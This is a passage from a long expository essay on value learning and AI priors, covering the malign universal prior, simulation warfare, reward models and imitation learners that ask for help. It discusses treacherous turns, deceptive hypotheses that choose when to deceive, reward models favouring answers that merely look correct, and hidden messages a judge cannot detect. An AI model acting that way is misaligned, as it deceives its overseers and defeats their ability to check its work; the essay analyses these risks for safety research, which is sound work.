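But this correction gives simulators a reason to build more learners, a problem Taylor calls "simulation warfare". Taylor imagines aliens who guess the sensor readings that a human-built learner will receive. The aliens build their own learners and feed them the same readings, followed by a message that would let the aliens take over the humans' system. If humans build one learner and the aliens build 999, a learner that knows only its own design and its readings so far should assign a 99.9% probability to seeing the aliens' message next. If several civilisations do this, their competition affects which message is most likely, but the humans' learner still predicts a message that aliens chose.

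Kosoy's physicalism addresses part of this problem by not counting identical copies. A rule against simulations would not be enough, because the aliens could build physical copies of the Earth, as in Wei Dai's scenario. Taylor calls these copies "zoo" Earths.

In 2021 Kosoy sketched another change to the weights, aimed at the bridge rules that connect physics to observations. Her prior first draws a program from the Solomonoff prior to serve as the physics. It then draws a simple machine, with many internal states and random connections between them, which turns the program's output into observations. Every hypothesis could therefore have a long bridge rule with little penalty, so simulators would gain little from having a short one.

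Christiano had tried something similar, but his version ran into trouble with giant universes that run every possible computation and rely on the bridge rule to select the right one. Kosoy calculated that a random machine would be very unlikely to make that selection. She also pointed out that her prior differs from the ordinary one only by a constant factor, but the simulators' advantage is a constant factor too. Christiano thought malign hypotheses might well outweigh the true one by 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

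Christiano and Kosoy also disagreed about how accurate a corrected prior must be. Christiano feared that an attacker would exploit any mistake the designers left in it. Kosoy expected most mistakes to be harmless. If a prior gives too much weight to a certain kind of universe, it also gives more weight to simulators from such universes. But those simulators will probably share the bias and target other universes of the same kind, which makes them less of a threat to ours.

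### Weighting situations by importance

Weighting situations by the importance of the AI's choice would favour a natural Earth, because a natural Earth can influence more of the universe than a zoo Earth can. But the measure of importance would have to be right from the start. Taylor notes that if it overvalues some barren region of space, aliens could give their zoo Earths access to that region and regain their advantage.

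Christiano suggested in 2021 that designers should make the learner reason at least as well as any attacker inside its hypotheses, rather than try to find every such correction in advance. He called this being "epistemically competitive". An attacker who notices that certain decisions are more important will simulate only those. The learner should notice their importance too, and care more about its choice in case it is facing one of them.

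For example, suppose one decision in 1,000 is important and the attacker simulates only that one. A prior that treats all 1,000 alike gives the attacker's hypothesis a 1,000-fold advantage, or about 10 bits. Under the honest hypothesis, giving the important decision 1,000 times as much weight cancels this advantage.

This would leave simulators with no blind spot to exploit, but designers would need a learner that reasons as well as a civilisation with billions of years to prepare. Christiano replied that people whose AI can't match its attackers will be in trouble for other reasons. Value learning adds the same difficulty UDT faced in the muman example, since an AI still inferring its utility function cannot yet tell which situations are important.

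### Kosoy's atheist prior

The most direct change would be to remove simulation hypotheses from the AI's prior. Kosoy calls the result an "atheist prior" and connects it to a hypothetical field, metacosmology. Researchers would work out which simple laws of nature produce intelligent life, what the resulting minds would want, and what resources their civilisations would have. From this they would estimate the probability of specific simulation hypotheses, which designers could then try to exclude.

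Kosoy says this might be very difficult in practice. She does not give reasons, but her list of questions suggests some. Nobody can observe the civilisations involved, and the exclusion would have to cover whichever simulators have the most weight. The research could also be dangerous. Kosoy warns that the people doing it would have to commit in advance not to give in to blackmail from potential simulators.

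An AI might also reconstruct the excluded hypotheses. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers whether a trained predictor would ignore the simulation hypothesis because it can perform well in training without it. The predictor may still consider the hypothesis if training produces a general search over possible explanations, because that search would include it as a side effect. An atheist prior would therefore have to restrict the AI's reasoning as well as the designer's initial list of programs.

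Making the simulation hypothesis improbable gives only limited protection. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that people can't safely ask a predictor to assume an event that is too unlikely relative to the probability of a simulation. Suppose the predictor gives one chance in a million to being in a simulation, and people ask what would follow from an event that has one chance in a billion in the real world. If simulators would produce the event 1% of the time, a simulation is ten times as likely as the real world to be the explanation.

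### What the altered priors cover and keep

All of these priors are over the AI's observations or the world that produces them. They do not determine a person's utility function, so an AI would still need a prior over utility functions and a model of how people make mistakes.

The speed prior departs furthest from the universal prior's weights. Leike and Hutter's broad definition requires every computable environment to have a fixed positive weight, but under a time penalty a program's weight keeps falling as it runs. The weights must still depend partly on program length, because infinitely many programs have the same running time and weights based on time alone would have an infinite sum. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* notes that such measures need an additional term for simplicity. A circuit's size can penalize both computation and complexity, because it is itself a kind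 of description length. The speed prior is therefore still "something like the universal prior" for the purposes of Christiano's claim, since any agent with a short and fast enough program can gain influence through it.

The corrections for the learner's situation and for importance stay closer to the universal prior, since they keep all the programs and adjust weights that still depend on length. An atheist prior could also weight programs by length, but it would exclude some of them. If designers could build it, it would avoid the danger behind the claim while keeping most of the universal prior's structure.

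Each change has a different drawback. A time penalty weakens the guarantee for worlds that are slow to compute, possibly including ours. A learner that knows its own situation must decide how to count its copies. Importance weights depend on values the learner may not have learned yet. With an atheist prior, the AI could never discover that it was in a simulation, even if its own developers were running one to test it.

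## Reward models: neural networks trained on human comparisons

Designers wrote down each prior considered so far, whether it weighted every program or a short list of rewards. Developers of language models usually don't write one down. They show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and train a neural network to predict the answers. This network, called a reward model, can score any output. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed this as a general approach to alignment. The reward model learns the user's goals from feedback, and a second system learns to achieve them by reinforcement learning on the scores.

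The approach assumes, first, that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Most humans learn what others want, and networks have learned other concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as the difference between pictures of cats and dogs. It also assumes that judging a result is often easier than producing it. Someone who can't write a sonnet may still be able to pick the better of two, so she can train a system to do something she couldn't demonstrate. Leike and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, because checking the answer can take as much work as finding it.

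### From comparisons to scores

Write r(A) for the score of output A. The usual model of the judge's choice is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the difference is 2 and the probability that the judge prefers A is 0.88. With equal scores it is 0.5. This is the Boltzmann model from inverse reinforcement learning with two options and α set to 1.

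Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the judge's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.13 if she chose A and 2.13 if she chose B, so an improbable choice changes the scores more.

The comparisons do not determine how the network will score outputs that nobody has judged. Suppose that in every pair the judges preferred the reply that was both longer and more accurate. A network that rewards length and one that rewards accuracy could fit these choices equally well, but they would score a long, false reply differently. The network's design and training procedure favor some functions over others. Which of the two networks training produces depends on this inductive bias, which acts as a prior.

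### The prior of an untrained network

An untrained network with random weights already computes some function. If we draw the weights at random many times, we can treat how often each function appears as the network's prior. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) for functions that take seven bits and return one. Each such function is a table of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) of them. The researchers drew 100 million sets of weights for a ten-layer network and estimated each table's description length with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression.

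The probability of a table fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its estimated description length, which is the same rate as in the universal prior. The rate matters because the number of tables grows roughly as 2^K. There are about a million times as many complex tables with K = 40 as simple ones with K = 20. If each complex table is a millionth as likely as each simple one, the two groups have the same total probability. If probability fell only half as fast, each complex table would be about a thousandth as likely, and the complex group would have about a thousand times the total probability of the simple group.

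To test whether this bias helps learning, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 entries and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ tables fit any 64 entries perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance. Networks with the full bias predicted simple tables much better than networks with the weakened one. The weakened bias still made the simplest tables about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average table, but that was not enough to offset the number of complex ones. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex tables. Small networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 photographs from standard image sets showed a similar pattern.

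This is good evidence that a preference for simple functions can come from the network itself, but much weaker evidence for a weighting of all programs. Lempel-Ziv compression detects repetition but would find nothing to compress in the first million binary digits of pi, which a short program can print. The universal prior gives those digits a high weight because of that program, and the experiment gives no evidence that a network would. In the preprint, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) wrote that much more work was needed to tell whether the connections with Solomonoff induction are "superficial or profound". In the published version, they also attribute much of the recent progress in large models to biases from the training procedure that go beyond this initial preference for simplicity.

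### Networks trained on the outputs of random programs

A more direct way to bring the universal prior into a network is through its training data. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and trained networks to predict the outputs, which were at most 256 symbols long. These outputs follow a finite version of the universal prior, so a network that predicted them as well as possible would make the same predictions as that prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove this, but only under assumptions about the network's capacity and training that they call unrealistic.

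Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five types of network in three sizes, for 500,000 steps with 128 sequences in each. Larger networks generally predicted better, and outputs of longer programs were harder to predict. All the networks beat a loose benchmark calculated from the programs that had produced the data. On 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, transformers showed a small gain in accuracy, but they did poorly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length they had trained on. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

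In this experiment, the researchers supplied the universal weighting by choosing the data. A reward model learns from human choices, and developers usually start with a language model already trained on human writing. The reward model's bias before the first comparison therefore reflects that writing as well as the network's design. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider human text an advantage in practice, because a universal machine may not give much weight to the tasks people care about.

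Some researchers think that ordinary training leads to something similar anyway. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, argue that a model that predicts the next piece of text on large and varied data implicitly compresses that data and approximates Bayesian inference. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* argues on theoretical grounds that this training objective is equivalent to a compression method and therefore favours simple models. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* goes further, suggesting that fitting a large function by gradient descent may approximate Solomonoff induction using little compute, but its author admits to a lot of hand-waving.

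*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) provides a counterexample for small models. Small networks trained on 165 gigabytes of raw text, images or audio could learn to compress several of these kinds of data well, but their skill generally transferred weakly to kinds they had not seen, unlike that of large foundation models. A network that approximates the universal prior well should adapt to a new kind of data once it has seen enough to identify the pattern.

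A close approximation to the ideal mixture can still fail badly in unusual environments. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor whose average penalty exceeds that of the ideal mixture by at most η bits. Averaged over environments by their prior weights, its extra squared error is at most about η. But in a single environment with description length K, the extra error can be of order η × 2^K. With η = 0.001 and constant factors ignored, that is about 1 for K = 10 and about a million for K = 30. The ideal mixture's total error grows only in proportion to K.

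The proof constructs a predictor that fails after a rare opening. Suppose an opening has a one-in-a-million probability, and the predictor gives even odds on each of the next 1,000 bits. This adds at most 0.001 bits to its average penalty, because the opening almost never occurs. In a deterministic environment that always begins this way, however, the total squared error is 500. Training that measures average performance would barely penalize the fault. The preprint shows that the guarantee that made the universal prior attractive can disappear when a network only approximates that prior, but it does not show that real networks have such faults.

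### Christiano's argument that networks use the wrong prior

In 2020 Christiano argued that fitting a neural network to data uses the wrong prior, and that this could be a safety problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later exposition of his ideas, quotes him as saying that networks use the "wrong universal prior, one that fails to really capture our beliefs". This wording helps interpret the 2016 claim, because it shows that by 2020 Christiano applied the term "universal prior" to a neural network's implicit prior and not only to Solomonoff's formula.

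His argument starts from the fact that a good explanation can enter a broad prior indirectly. He imagines a programming language in which every character has to appear ten times in a row. If the best program for some data has 1,000 characters in a normal language, it takes 10,000 in the repetitive one. But a 200-character interpreter for the normal language takes only 2,000 characters in the repetitive language, and it can then run the original program unchanged. The total is 3,000 characters, so the shortest explanation goes through the better language.

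Christiano thinks agents could play the role of the interpreter. An agent that wants to predict well can reason about which worlds are plausible, which gives it a better prior than a random choice of program. If such an agent has a short description, the outer prior may favour predicting through it. This extends his malign-prior argument to networks, since the agent need not live in a simulated universe and could instead be a goal-directed process that training has produced inside the network.

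Christiano had two worries about the result. The first was that, on questions whose answers people cannot check, a network might learn to give whatever answer would look best to the people training it rather than the accurate one. Both policies do well on questions people can check, and the first may be simpler because it depends only on what people can see. The second worry was that an agent inside the network might make a treacherous turn once nobody can check its predictions. He was unsure how serious either problem would be in practice, but considered both huge obstacles in theory.

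The first worry applies directly to reward models, because their training data are judges' preferences. A model that scores answers by whether they look correct to the judges fits those data at least as well as one that scores them by whether they are correct, and fits better wherever the judges made mistakes.

### Learning the prior

Christiano's remedy, which he called learning the prior, was to have human judgement supply the prior. Other researchers call it imitative generalisation. Suppose that people have labelled one set of cases and need predictions for a rather different set. The developers look for a text Z, such as a few pages of background assumptions and rules of thumb, that maximises

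P(Z) × P(labels | cases, Z).

A person estimates both factors by judging how plausible Z is before seeing the labelled cases and predicting what the labels would be if everything in Z were true. Networks can learn to imitate these estimates, so she does not have to make them for every text and every case. Once the developers have found the best Z, people use it to label a random sample of the new cases, and a network trained on that sample labels the rest. The network does not have to generalize from the old cases to the new ones, because people have already done so using Z.

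In the earlier example, one text might describe longer replies as better and another might describe accurate replies as better. If both predict the judges' choices equally well and a person finds the second 50 times as plausible, the second ends up 50 times as probable. But suppose that tired judges sometimes chose a long, false reply, so that the first text gives each recorded choice a probability of 0.90 on average and the second only 0.88. This small advantage cancels the person's preference after about 175 comparisons, and beyond that the first text is more probable. A human prior therefore helps most when the texts predict the data equally well. Developers still need a model of the judges' systematic errors, as in inverse reinforcement learning.

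The main objection is that Z would have to be very large. A few pages could not contain everything that a large network learns from its data, so a system limited to them would perform worse than an ordinary network. Christiano considered replacing the pages with a library of books, or with something even larger that people could consult through another model, a small piece at a time. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to letting someone use Wikipedia for a few hours before answering each question. Reading a small part of Z may be enough to predict one label, but it is much harder to see how someone could judge the plausibility of the whole of Z that way.

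About a year later, Christiano moved away from using a separate model to describe Z. He concluded that Z would have to reflect something like the structure of the ordinary network that the method was supposed to replace. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving likewise thought in 2022 that Z would probably end up as the weights of a network. People would then have to judge the plausibility of billions of numbers, which requires a way to translate the network's knowledge into terms they understand. If researchers could do that, they might inspect the ordinary network instead. Beth Barnes, who also worked on the idea, said nobody had a version that seemed likely to work, though she thought the direction was right. Christiano was more optimistic about the practical machine learning problems, unless they turned out to be impossible.

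It is also uncertain how much a human prior would protect against simulators. A commenter suggested that the right prior might not give a low probability to being in a simulation. Christiano replied that, by a simple count, the vast majority of people like us are in simulations, but he thought the answer was unclear under a more realistic measure.

### A utility function or a local score

Leike and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that networks perform poorly outside their training distribution, though they did not think this contradicted their first assumption. The problem is acute for a reward model because training a system on its scores changes which outputs appear. An average squared error of 0.01 on ordinary outputs could come entirely from an error of 10 points on one output in 10,000. Ten points correspond to odds of about 22,000 to 1 in the judge's choice, and a system that searches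 for high scores will search for the outputs that the reward model overrates by this much.

A theorem by Li and Teng describes the same effect for sequence predictors. If no environment is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the average extra error is at most of order log C + Cη. With η = 0.001, the second term is 0.01 for a tenfold shift and 1,000 for a millionfold shift. The theorem also supports a partial remedy. If the developers give a family of rare cases a share λ of the training data, the corresponding term for that family is η/λ, however rare the family was before. Leike and colleagues' design allows for something similar, because the user keeps giving feedback while the agent learns and can judge strange outputs as they appear, though she can correct only the errors she notices.

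A reward model may not contain a utility function even if it predicts every judgement perfectly. If judges compare only replies to the same request, adding 100 points to the score of every reply to a request for a poem changes none of the predicted choices. The scores therefore don't establish whether a good poem is worth more than a good medical answer. A utility function must rank such outcomes, because an agent that acts in the world has to choose between situations as well as between replies.

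Reward differences also measure the wrong thing. Under the logistic model, they measure how reliably judges choose one output over another, not how much better it is. If 99% of judges prefer a letter without a spelling mistake, the difference is 4.6 points. If 60% prefer the safer of two plans for a dam, it is 0.4 points. An agent that treated these as differences in utility would accept the less safe dam to avoid the spelling mistake.

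A reward model is therefore better described as a local score, useful for ranking outputs similar to those that people have compared. Leike and colleagues hoped for something more general. They pointed out that if aligned behaviour is possible at all, some reward function produces it, such as one that rewards an agent only while its whole history belongs to the set of acceptable histories. Even if such a function exists, a network trained on comparisons may not find it.

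### What the network's prior covers

A reward model's prior covers the scoring functions its network can express. The logistic formula fixes the model of the judge in advance. Nobody specifies a prior over the world, but the network gets assumptions about it from its training text.

A network of fixed size cannot express every program, and it performs a limited amount of computation before it gives a score. Writing out its reasoning first lets it compute for longer, but still not for the 2⁶⁰ steps that a simulated civilisation might need. Its weighting favours simple functions, at least in small tests, so it shares the universal prior's preference for short descriptions but not its coverage of all programs. Whether this counts as "something like the universal prior" depends on how loosely one reads the phrase, which Christiano used loosely in 2020.

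A reward model with no simplicity bias would be useless, since Mingard and colleagues' unbiased learner did no better than chance on entries it had not seen. Excluding the missing programs from consideration does much less harm in everyday scoring, where no one needs a guarantee about every computable world. It also prevents simulators from gaining influence by having their universe run inside the network. Simulators could still matter if the network reasoned about them abstractly, as in Kosoy's original comment, but the experiments on simplicity bias did not test for this. The agents in Christiano's 2020 argument are a more immediate concern for reward models, because training could produce them without any simulated universe.

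## Learning to imitate or to win approval instead of recovering a utility function

A reward model can rank replies without containing a utility function. Some researchers would have the AI predict what a person would do or approve of, one action at a time, instead of recovering a utility function. Christiano calls such systems act-based and includes three kinds. Imitation learners take the action the user would tell them to take, narrow value learners take the action the user would prefer, and approval-directed agents take the action the user would approve of most.

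### Approval-directed agents

Suppose an office robot can make a colleague a cup of tea, ask what she would like, or order a thousand boxes of tea. It predicts that she would rate these actions 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, so it makes the tea. A robot that had inferred a utility function in which more tea is always better would order the boxes.

Her ratings can still take consequences into account, since people approve of plans whose consequences they like. But she evaluates the plans, and the robot only predicts her ratings. Ideally it predicts the rating she would give after a lot of thought, not her first reaction. One commenter illustrates the difference with the chess program AlphaZero. The move its network suggests immediately corresponds to a first reaction, and the move it selects after searching ahead corresponds to a considered preference. Both concern the next move, whereas winning the game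 is a long-term goal.

Christiano argues that act-based systems tolerate some errors well. Even a very vague understanding of people is enough to predict that a user would not approve of an action that kills her, take that action herself or want it taken. The system would take a disastrous action only if its designers made a very large mistake in the model of the user or in the framework around it.

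### Checking predictions against behaviour

In the forum discussion of Kosoy's plan to infer values from a person's program, one participant, apparently Taylor, gave another reason to prefer short-term predictions. If an AI predicts that the colleague will choose tea tomorrow, its designers can check the prediction the next day, but they would get no such feedback if it extracted the wrong utility function. They would therefore have to get their whole theory of the person right at the first attempt, including decision theory and what the participant called the "one true prior". For predicting behaviour, a somewhat wrong prior is probably good enough.

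This argument bears on Christiano's claim because it suggests that an AI needs less from its prior if it only predicts people. But checking predictions does not rule out a treacherous turn, so designers also need a way to handle hypotheses that have been right so far.

Kosoy replied that designers could leave the psychology to the AI if they could specify what would count as success. She imagined humans studying a cooperative alien species, the Zerg, with values and biases unlike ours. After generations of work, thousands of brilliant people would probably understand what the Zerg want, and they could repeat the process with other species. She compared this to discovering physical laws, a process that Solomonoff induction describes mathematically, and expected that value inference could be described in a similar way. She agreed that testing an extracted utility function is very hard. Designers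 could have a powerful mathematical system use the function to compare simple scenarios, but many errors would show up only in complicated ones.

She also thought the alternatives had dangers. People judge badly in the short term, so an AI that serves their immediate preferences might be like an ape with access to nuclear missile controls. An AI that seeks approval has less reason to take over the world, but it might produce extremely persuasive ideas that spread from person to person. And a plan that kills everyone is bad because of its consequences, no matter who approved it.

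Christiano was among those in the discussion who doubted that people have a fixed utility function to extract. He asked what the procedure would infer from a committee. Kosoy answered that if the members always choose efficiently, meaning that no alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off, their choices maximise some weighted sum of their utilities. Christiano objected that hardly any real committee has reached such a compromise, and that assuming it had would leave the difficulty unaddressed.

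Her response was that good inference would recover what people choose after long thought. Suppose a man is initially 90% sure that homeopathy works. He takes a homeopathic pill when he is in a hurry, but when he has time to think, he realises that controlled trials are reliable and takes the pill they favour. An AI that considers both kinds of choice could conclude that he wants whichever pill works and that his hurried choices reflect poor reasoning. The AI would need a good model of how his reasoning improves with time, and the designers would again have little feedback on whether it had one.

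Approval has a related weakness, because a judge can rate only what she understands. Christiano gave the example of a judge who strongly objects to hidden messages in an AI's outputs but cannot distinguish them from random noise. She will give a high rating to a report that contains one, although she would reject it if she knew about the message. Christiano used the term "informed oversight problem" for the task of giving a judge enough information. He said he would feel very good about building up capable systems through approval if researchers could solve it.

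### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

An imitator does not need ratings, but it still has to predict the person reliably. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that asks for help when its plausible models of the person, whom they call the demonstrator, disagree. Earlier theoretical work assumed that the environment restarts regularly, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues wanted guarantees that hold without restarts.

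The imitator has a countable list of models, each of which gives the probability that the demonstrator will take each action after any history. It starts with a prior weight for each model and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it selects a top set of models. The designer chooses a small number α, and a model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all others with equal or greater weight.

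For example, suppose three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The second model qualifies because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.3), or 0.18, but the third does not because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1), or 0.2. Suppose also that the first model gives tea a probability of 0.7 and coffee 0.3, while the second gives each 0.5. The imitator uses the lower of the two probabilities for each action, so it picks tea with probability 0.5 and coffee with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

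This rule limits what simulated agents can do. Suppose one model in the top set contains simulators who have predicted the demonstrator perfectly for years and now predict that she will hand over the company's bank password. If the true model is also in the set and gives this action zero probability, the imitator will not take it without asking. When it asks, the demonstrator acts as she normally would, and the simulators' model loses weight. Kosoy's mumans are also harmless to an imitator as long as they behave exactly like humans, because the imitator copies behaviour and never acts on the values behind it.

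### The guarantees and their size

Cohen and colleagues assume that the true model of the demonstrator is on the list, with a prior weight w greater than zero. The probability that the true model stays in the top set forever is then at least 1 − α/w. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, this lower bound is 99%. The designer therefore has to estimate w and set α well below it, and the researchers offer no general advice on how to do so.

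A smaller α makes the imitator safer but lets more models into the top set, so it asks more often. Write θ for the probability of asking at a given step and A for the number of possible actions. The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

This sum is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often, though it might never stop. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and keep asking indefinitely, but the sum of θ³ would stay below 3.

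With two actions and the values of w and α above, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁵, so the imitator could ask at every step for quadrillions of steps without exceeding it. In a small experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the imitator asked far less often. A simulated demonstrator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency by specifying four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator considered about half a million models of the demonstrator's choices. At one point the models in its top set gave one combination of features probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so it used 0.11. Each of the 20 runs lasted 32,768 steps, and about three-eighths of the steps brought a request from a client. The imitator asked an average of 487 times per run, and no client left in any run. However, the models it considered included the true one, as the theorem requires.

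The main safety result concerns events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator always acted herself. In the tea and coffee example, suppose the second model is true. The imitator picks tea by itself with probability 0.5, and the demonstrator adds 0.1 by picking tea half the times it asks her, so the total is 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5. In general, as long as the true model is in the top set, an action becomes at most 1 + θ times as probable as it would have been under the demonstrator, so an event she would never cause remains impossible.

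The guarantee is weaker for events that are merely unlikely, because small increases can compound over many steps. It also requires that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Under this condition, the theorem gives an upper limit on such an event's probability under the imitator. This limit tends to zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, but very slowly. With two actions, the same values of w and α, and 1,000 steps, the limit falls below 100% only if the demonstrator would cause the event with a probability of less than one in 10 to the power of 7 million. The result shows that a safe imitator of this kind is possible in principle, but it gives no useful assurance about, say, a one-in-a-billion accident. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether they can improve the dependence on α.

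### How many questions malign hypotheses could force

When Cohen presented the work in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano apparently responded with a case that would make the imitator ask far too often. The case has N models, only one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. At each decision, all the bad models might agree on a catastrophic action, or all but one might predict correctly while the last predicts that the correct action would be a catastrophe. The imitator cannot tell these situations apart, so it has to ask every time.

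The number of questions then grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought that a correct model of a person probably has a prior weight w below 2 to the power of minus 100 trillion, which would make the number of questions hopelessly large. Ordinary Bayesian prediction avoids this problem because its errors grow only with the logarithm of 1/w, which would be about 100 trillion.

Cohen agreed that the case was possible and said his own bound was even worse, but he found the case preposterous as a description of the real world because most wrong models make mistakes early. If the first observation were a paragraph someone had written, he expected at least half of the models with more weight than the truth to have predicted something else. As long as this continues, the truth gains weight exponentially. Later, the remaining rivals might be models that can predict correctly but choose when to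 deceive. The number of questions would then depend on the correct model's weight relative to theirs. Cohen also expected many deceptive models to pick the same especially good moments to deceive, so one question would eliminate several of them.

An observation that excludes half the rivals recovers only one bit, so a deficit of 100 trillion bits would require 100 trillion such observations. A whole paragraph can exclude much more than half, but the early phase could still need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues suggest having the demonstrator choose every action for an initial period, then using the weights at the end of that period as the new prior.

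Kosoy, who apparently wrote the next proposal in the thread, sketched a simpler algorithm with a better bound. It assumes two actions and models that make definite predictions. It also assumes that the correct model has a prior weight of at least δ and that the malign models have a combined prior weight of at most ε. The algorithm adds up the weights of the surviving models that support each action. It acts without asking when these models all agree or when one action leads by more than ε, since removing the malign models could not reverse such a lead. Otherwise, it asks.

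While the surviving models have a total weight much greater than ε, the algorithm asks only when they are split almost evenly, so each answer eliminates about half the weight. After that, each answer eliminates at least one model with a weight of at least δ. The number of questions is therefore roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.00001, this is about 10 + 100 = 110 questions, ignoring constant factors.

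Christiano accepted that this settled the matter for people who behave deterministically. For people who behave partly at random, he expected the algorithm to need something like ε²/δ² questions, because malign models could then shift probabilities slightly instead of making definite false predictions. But if ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, as he feared, the algorithm would need at least about 10³⁰ questions even in the deterministic case. Kosoy first replied that the ratio could be that large only if we were almost certainly in a malign simulation. She withdrew this after Christiano reminded her of the simulators' shorter bridge rules, and then proposed making those rules random.

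The amount of computation could also be a problem. Christiano expected efficient learning methods to run one good hypothesis most of the time, much as training usually produces a single neural network. Comparing ε/δ hypotheses would multiply the computation needed for each prediction. Kosoy hoped that an efficient learner could consider several plausible hypotheses, since simulators must themselves think about both their own world and the one they are attacking. One of her suggestions was to train a second network to make the opposite prediction and compare how easily each network learned. Christiano doubted that anyone knew how to write an algorithm that reliably finds the right hypotheses.

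Asking for help may also be dangerous when action is urgent. If many AIs depend on similar models, they might all stop at once. In response, Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that would work out how to organise the world, instead of trillions of robots that each need supervision.

### From imitation to warnings about harm

Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues applied a similar idea to an AI that warns about harm in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their oracle compares theories of the world to estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Because the true theory is unknown, the oracle looks for the plausible theory that gives the highest probability of harm. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the real probability cannot be higher than this estimate. Suppose three plausible theories give an action a 0.1%, 0.3% and 4%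 chance of causing harm. A system that blocks anything above 1% would block this action because of the 4% estimate.

Simulated agents could no longer get a dangerous action approved by calling it safe, provided that the true theory remained plausible. They could still block useful actions by predicting harm, and since those actions would never be taken, they would never produce the evidence to refute the prediction. The oracle also needs someone to define harm, and it needs theories of the world, whereas the imitator needs only a model of one person's responses.

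In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a broader design called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals in the world. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the risk of another AI's actions. It would not need to recover anyone's whole utility function, though its definition of harm would still contain judgements about what matters.

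### Whether this is still value learning

Christiano's claim was about proposals for recovering a utility function. An imitator recovers a policy, and the oracle estimates the probability of harm, so neither would refute the claim even if it used no broad prior. Approval is closer to the borderline, because a function that rates each action between 0 and 1 looks like a utility function. However, it scores single actions as a person would judge them and does not rank possible futures independently of that judgement.

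Changing the goal in this way can still be a sensible response to the claim, because someone who wants a useful AI may not care whether it ever has a complete account of human values. But an imitator will repeat the demonstrator's mistakes and cannot be much more capable than she is, except by working faster or in greater numbers. If the colleague would be happier without sugar, a value learner might discover this and help her give it up, while an imitator of her would keep taking it.

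An AI designed without a utility function may still end up representing one. One commenter argued that to imitate a goal-directed person in unfamiliar situations, an AI would probably have to reason toward goals in the same way she does. It would then need some internal account of what she is trying to achieve, and if that account were wrong, its actions could be wrong too. With imitation, though, the designers can compare the AI's actions with hers and correct them, at least in situations where someone asks her what she would do.

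### What the imitator needs from its prior

The imitator's prior covers the demonstrator's policy, but not utility functions or the environment, which supplies its own responses. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen notes that the imitator can be bigger than the person it models, so it avoids the usual difficulty of an AI having to model a world that contains it. Kosoy's 2016 argument relied on that difficulty. However, an accurate model of a person may still have to include much of what that person knows about the world.

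Cohen and colleagues suggest, as one suitable prior, all programs that compute a policy in linear time, each weighted by 2 to the minus its length. Apart from the time limit, this is the universal prior applied to a person. But their theorems hold for any countable list of models that contains the true one, with any positive weights, and their experiment used a handwritten list. The universal prior is therefore optional, and is useful mainly to a designer who cannot write a list that is sure to include a model of the demonstrator.

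A shorter list would exclude many malign models and reduce the number of questions. But if it left out the true model, every model on it could predict the same wrong action, and the imitator would take it without asking. The results require the true model to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues call a main weakness because no computational model will match a real person exactly. They think it plausible that a close enough approximation would also keep bad events unlikely, but they leave the proof to future work.
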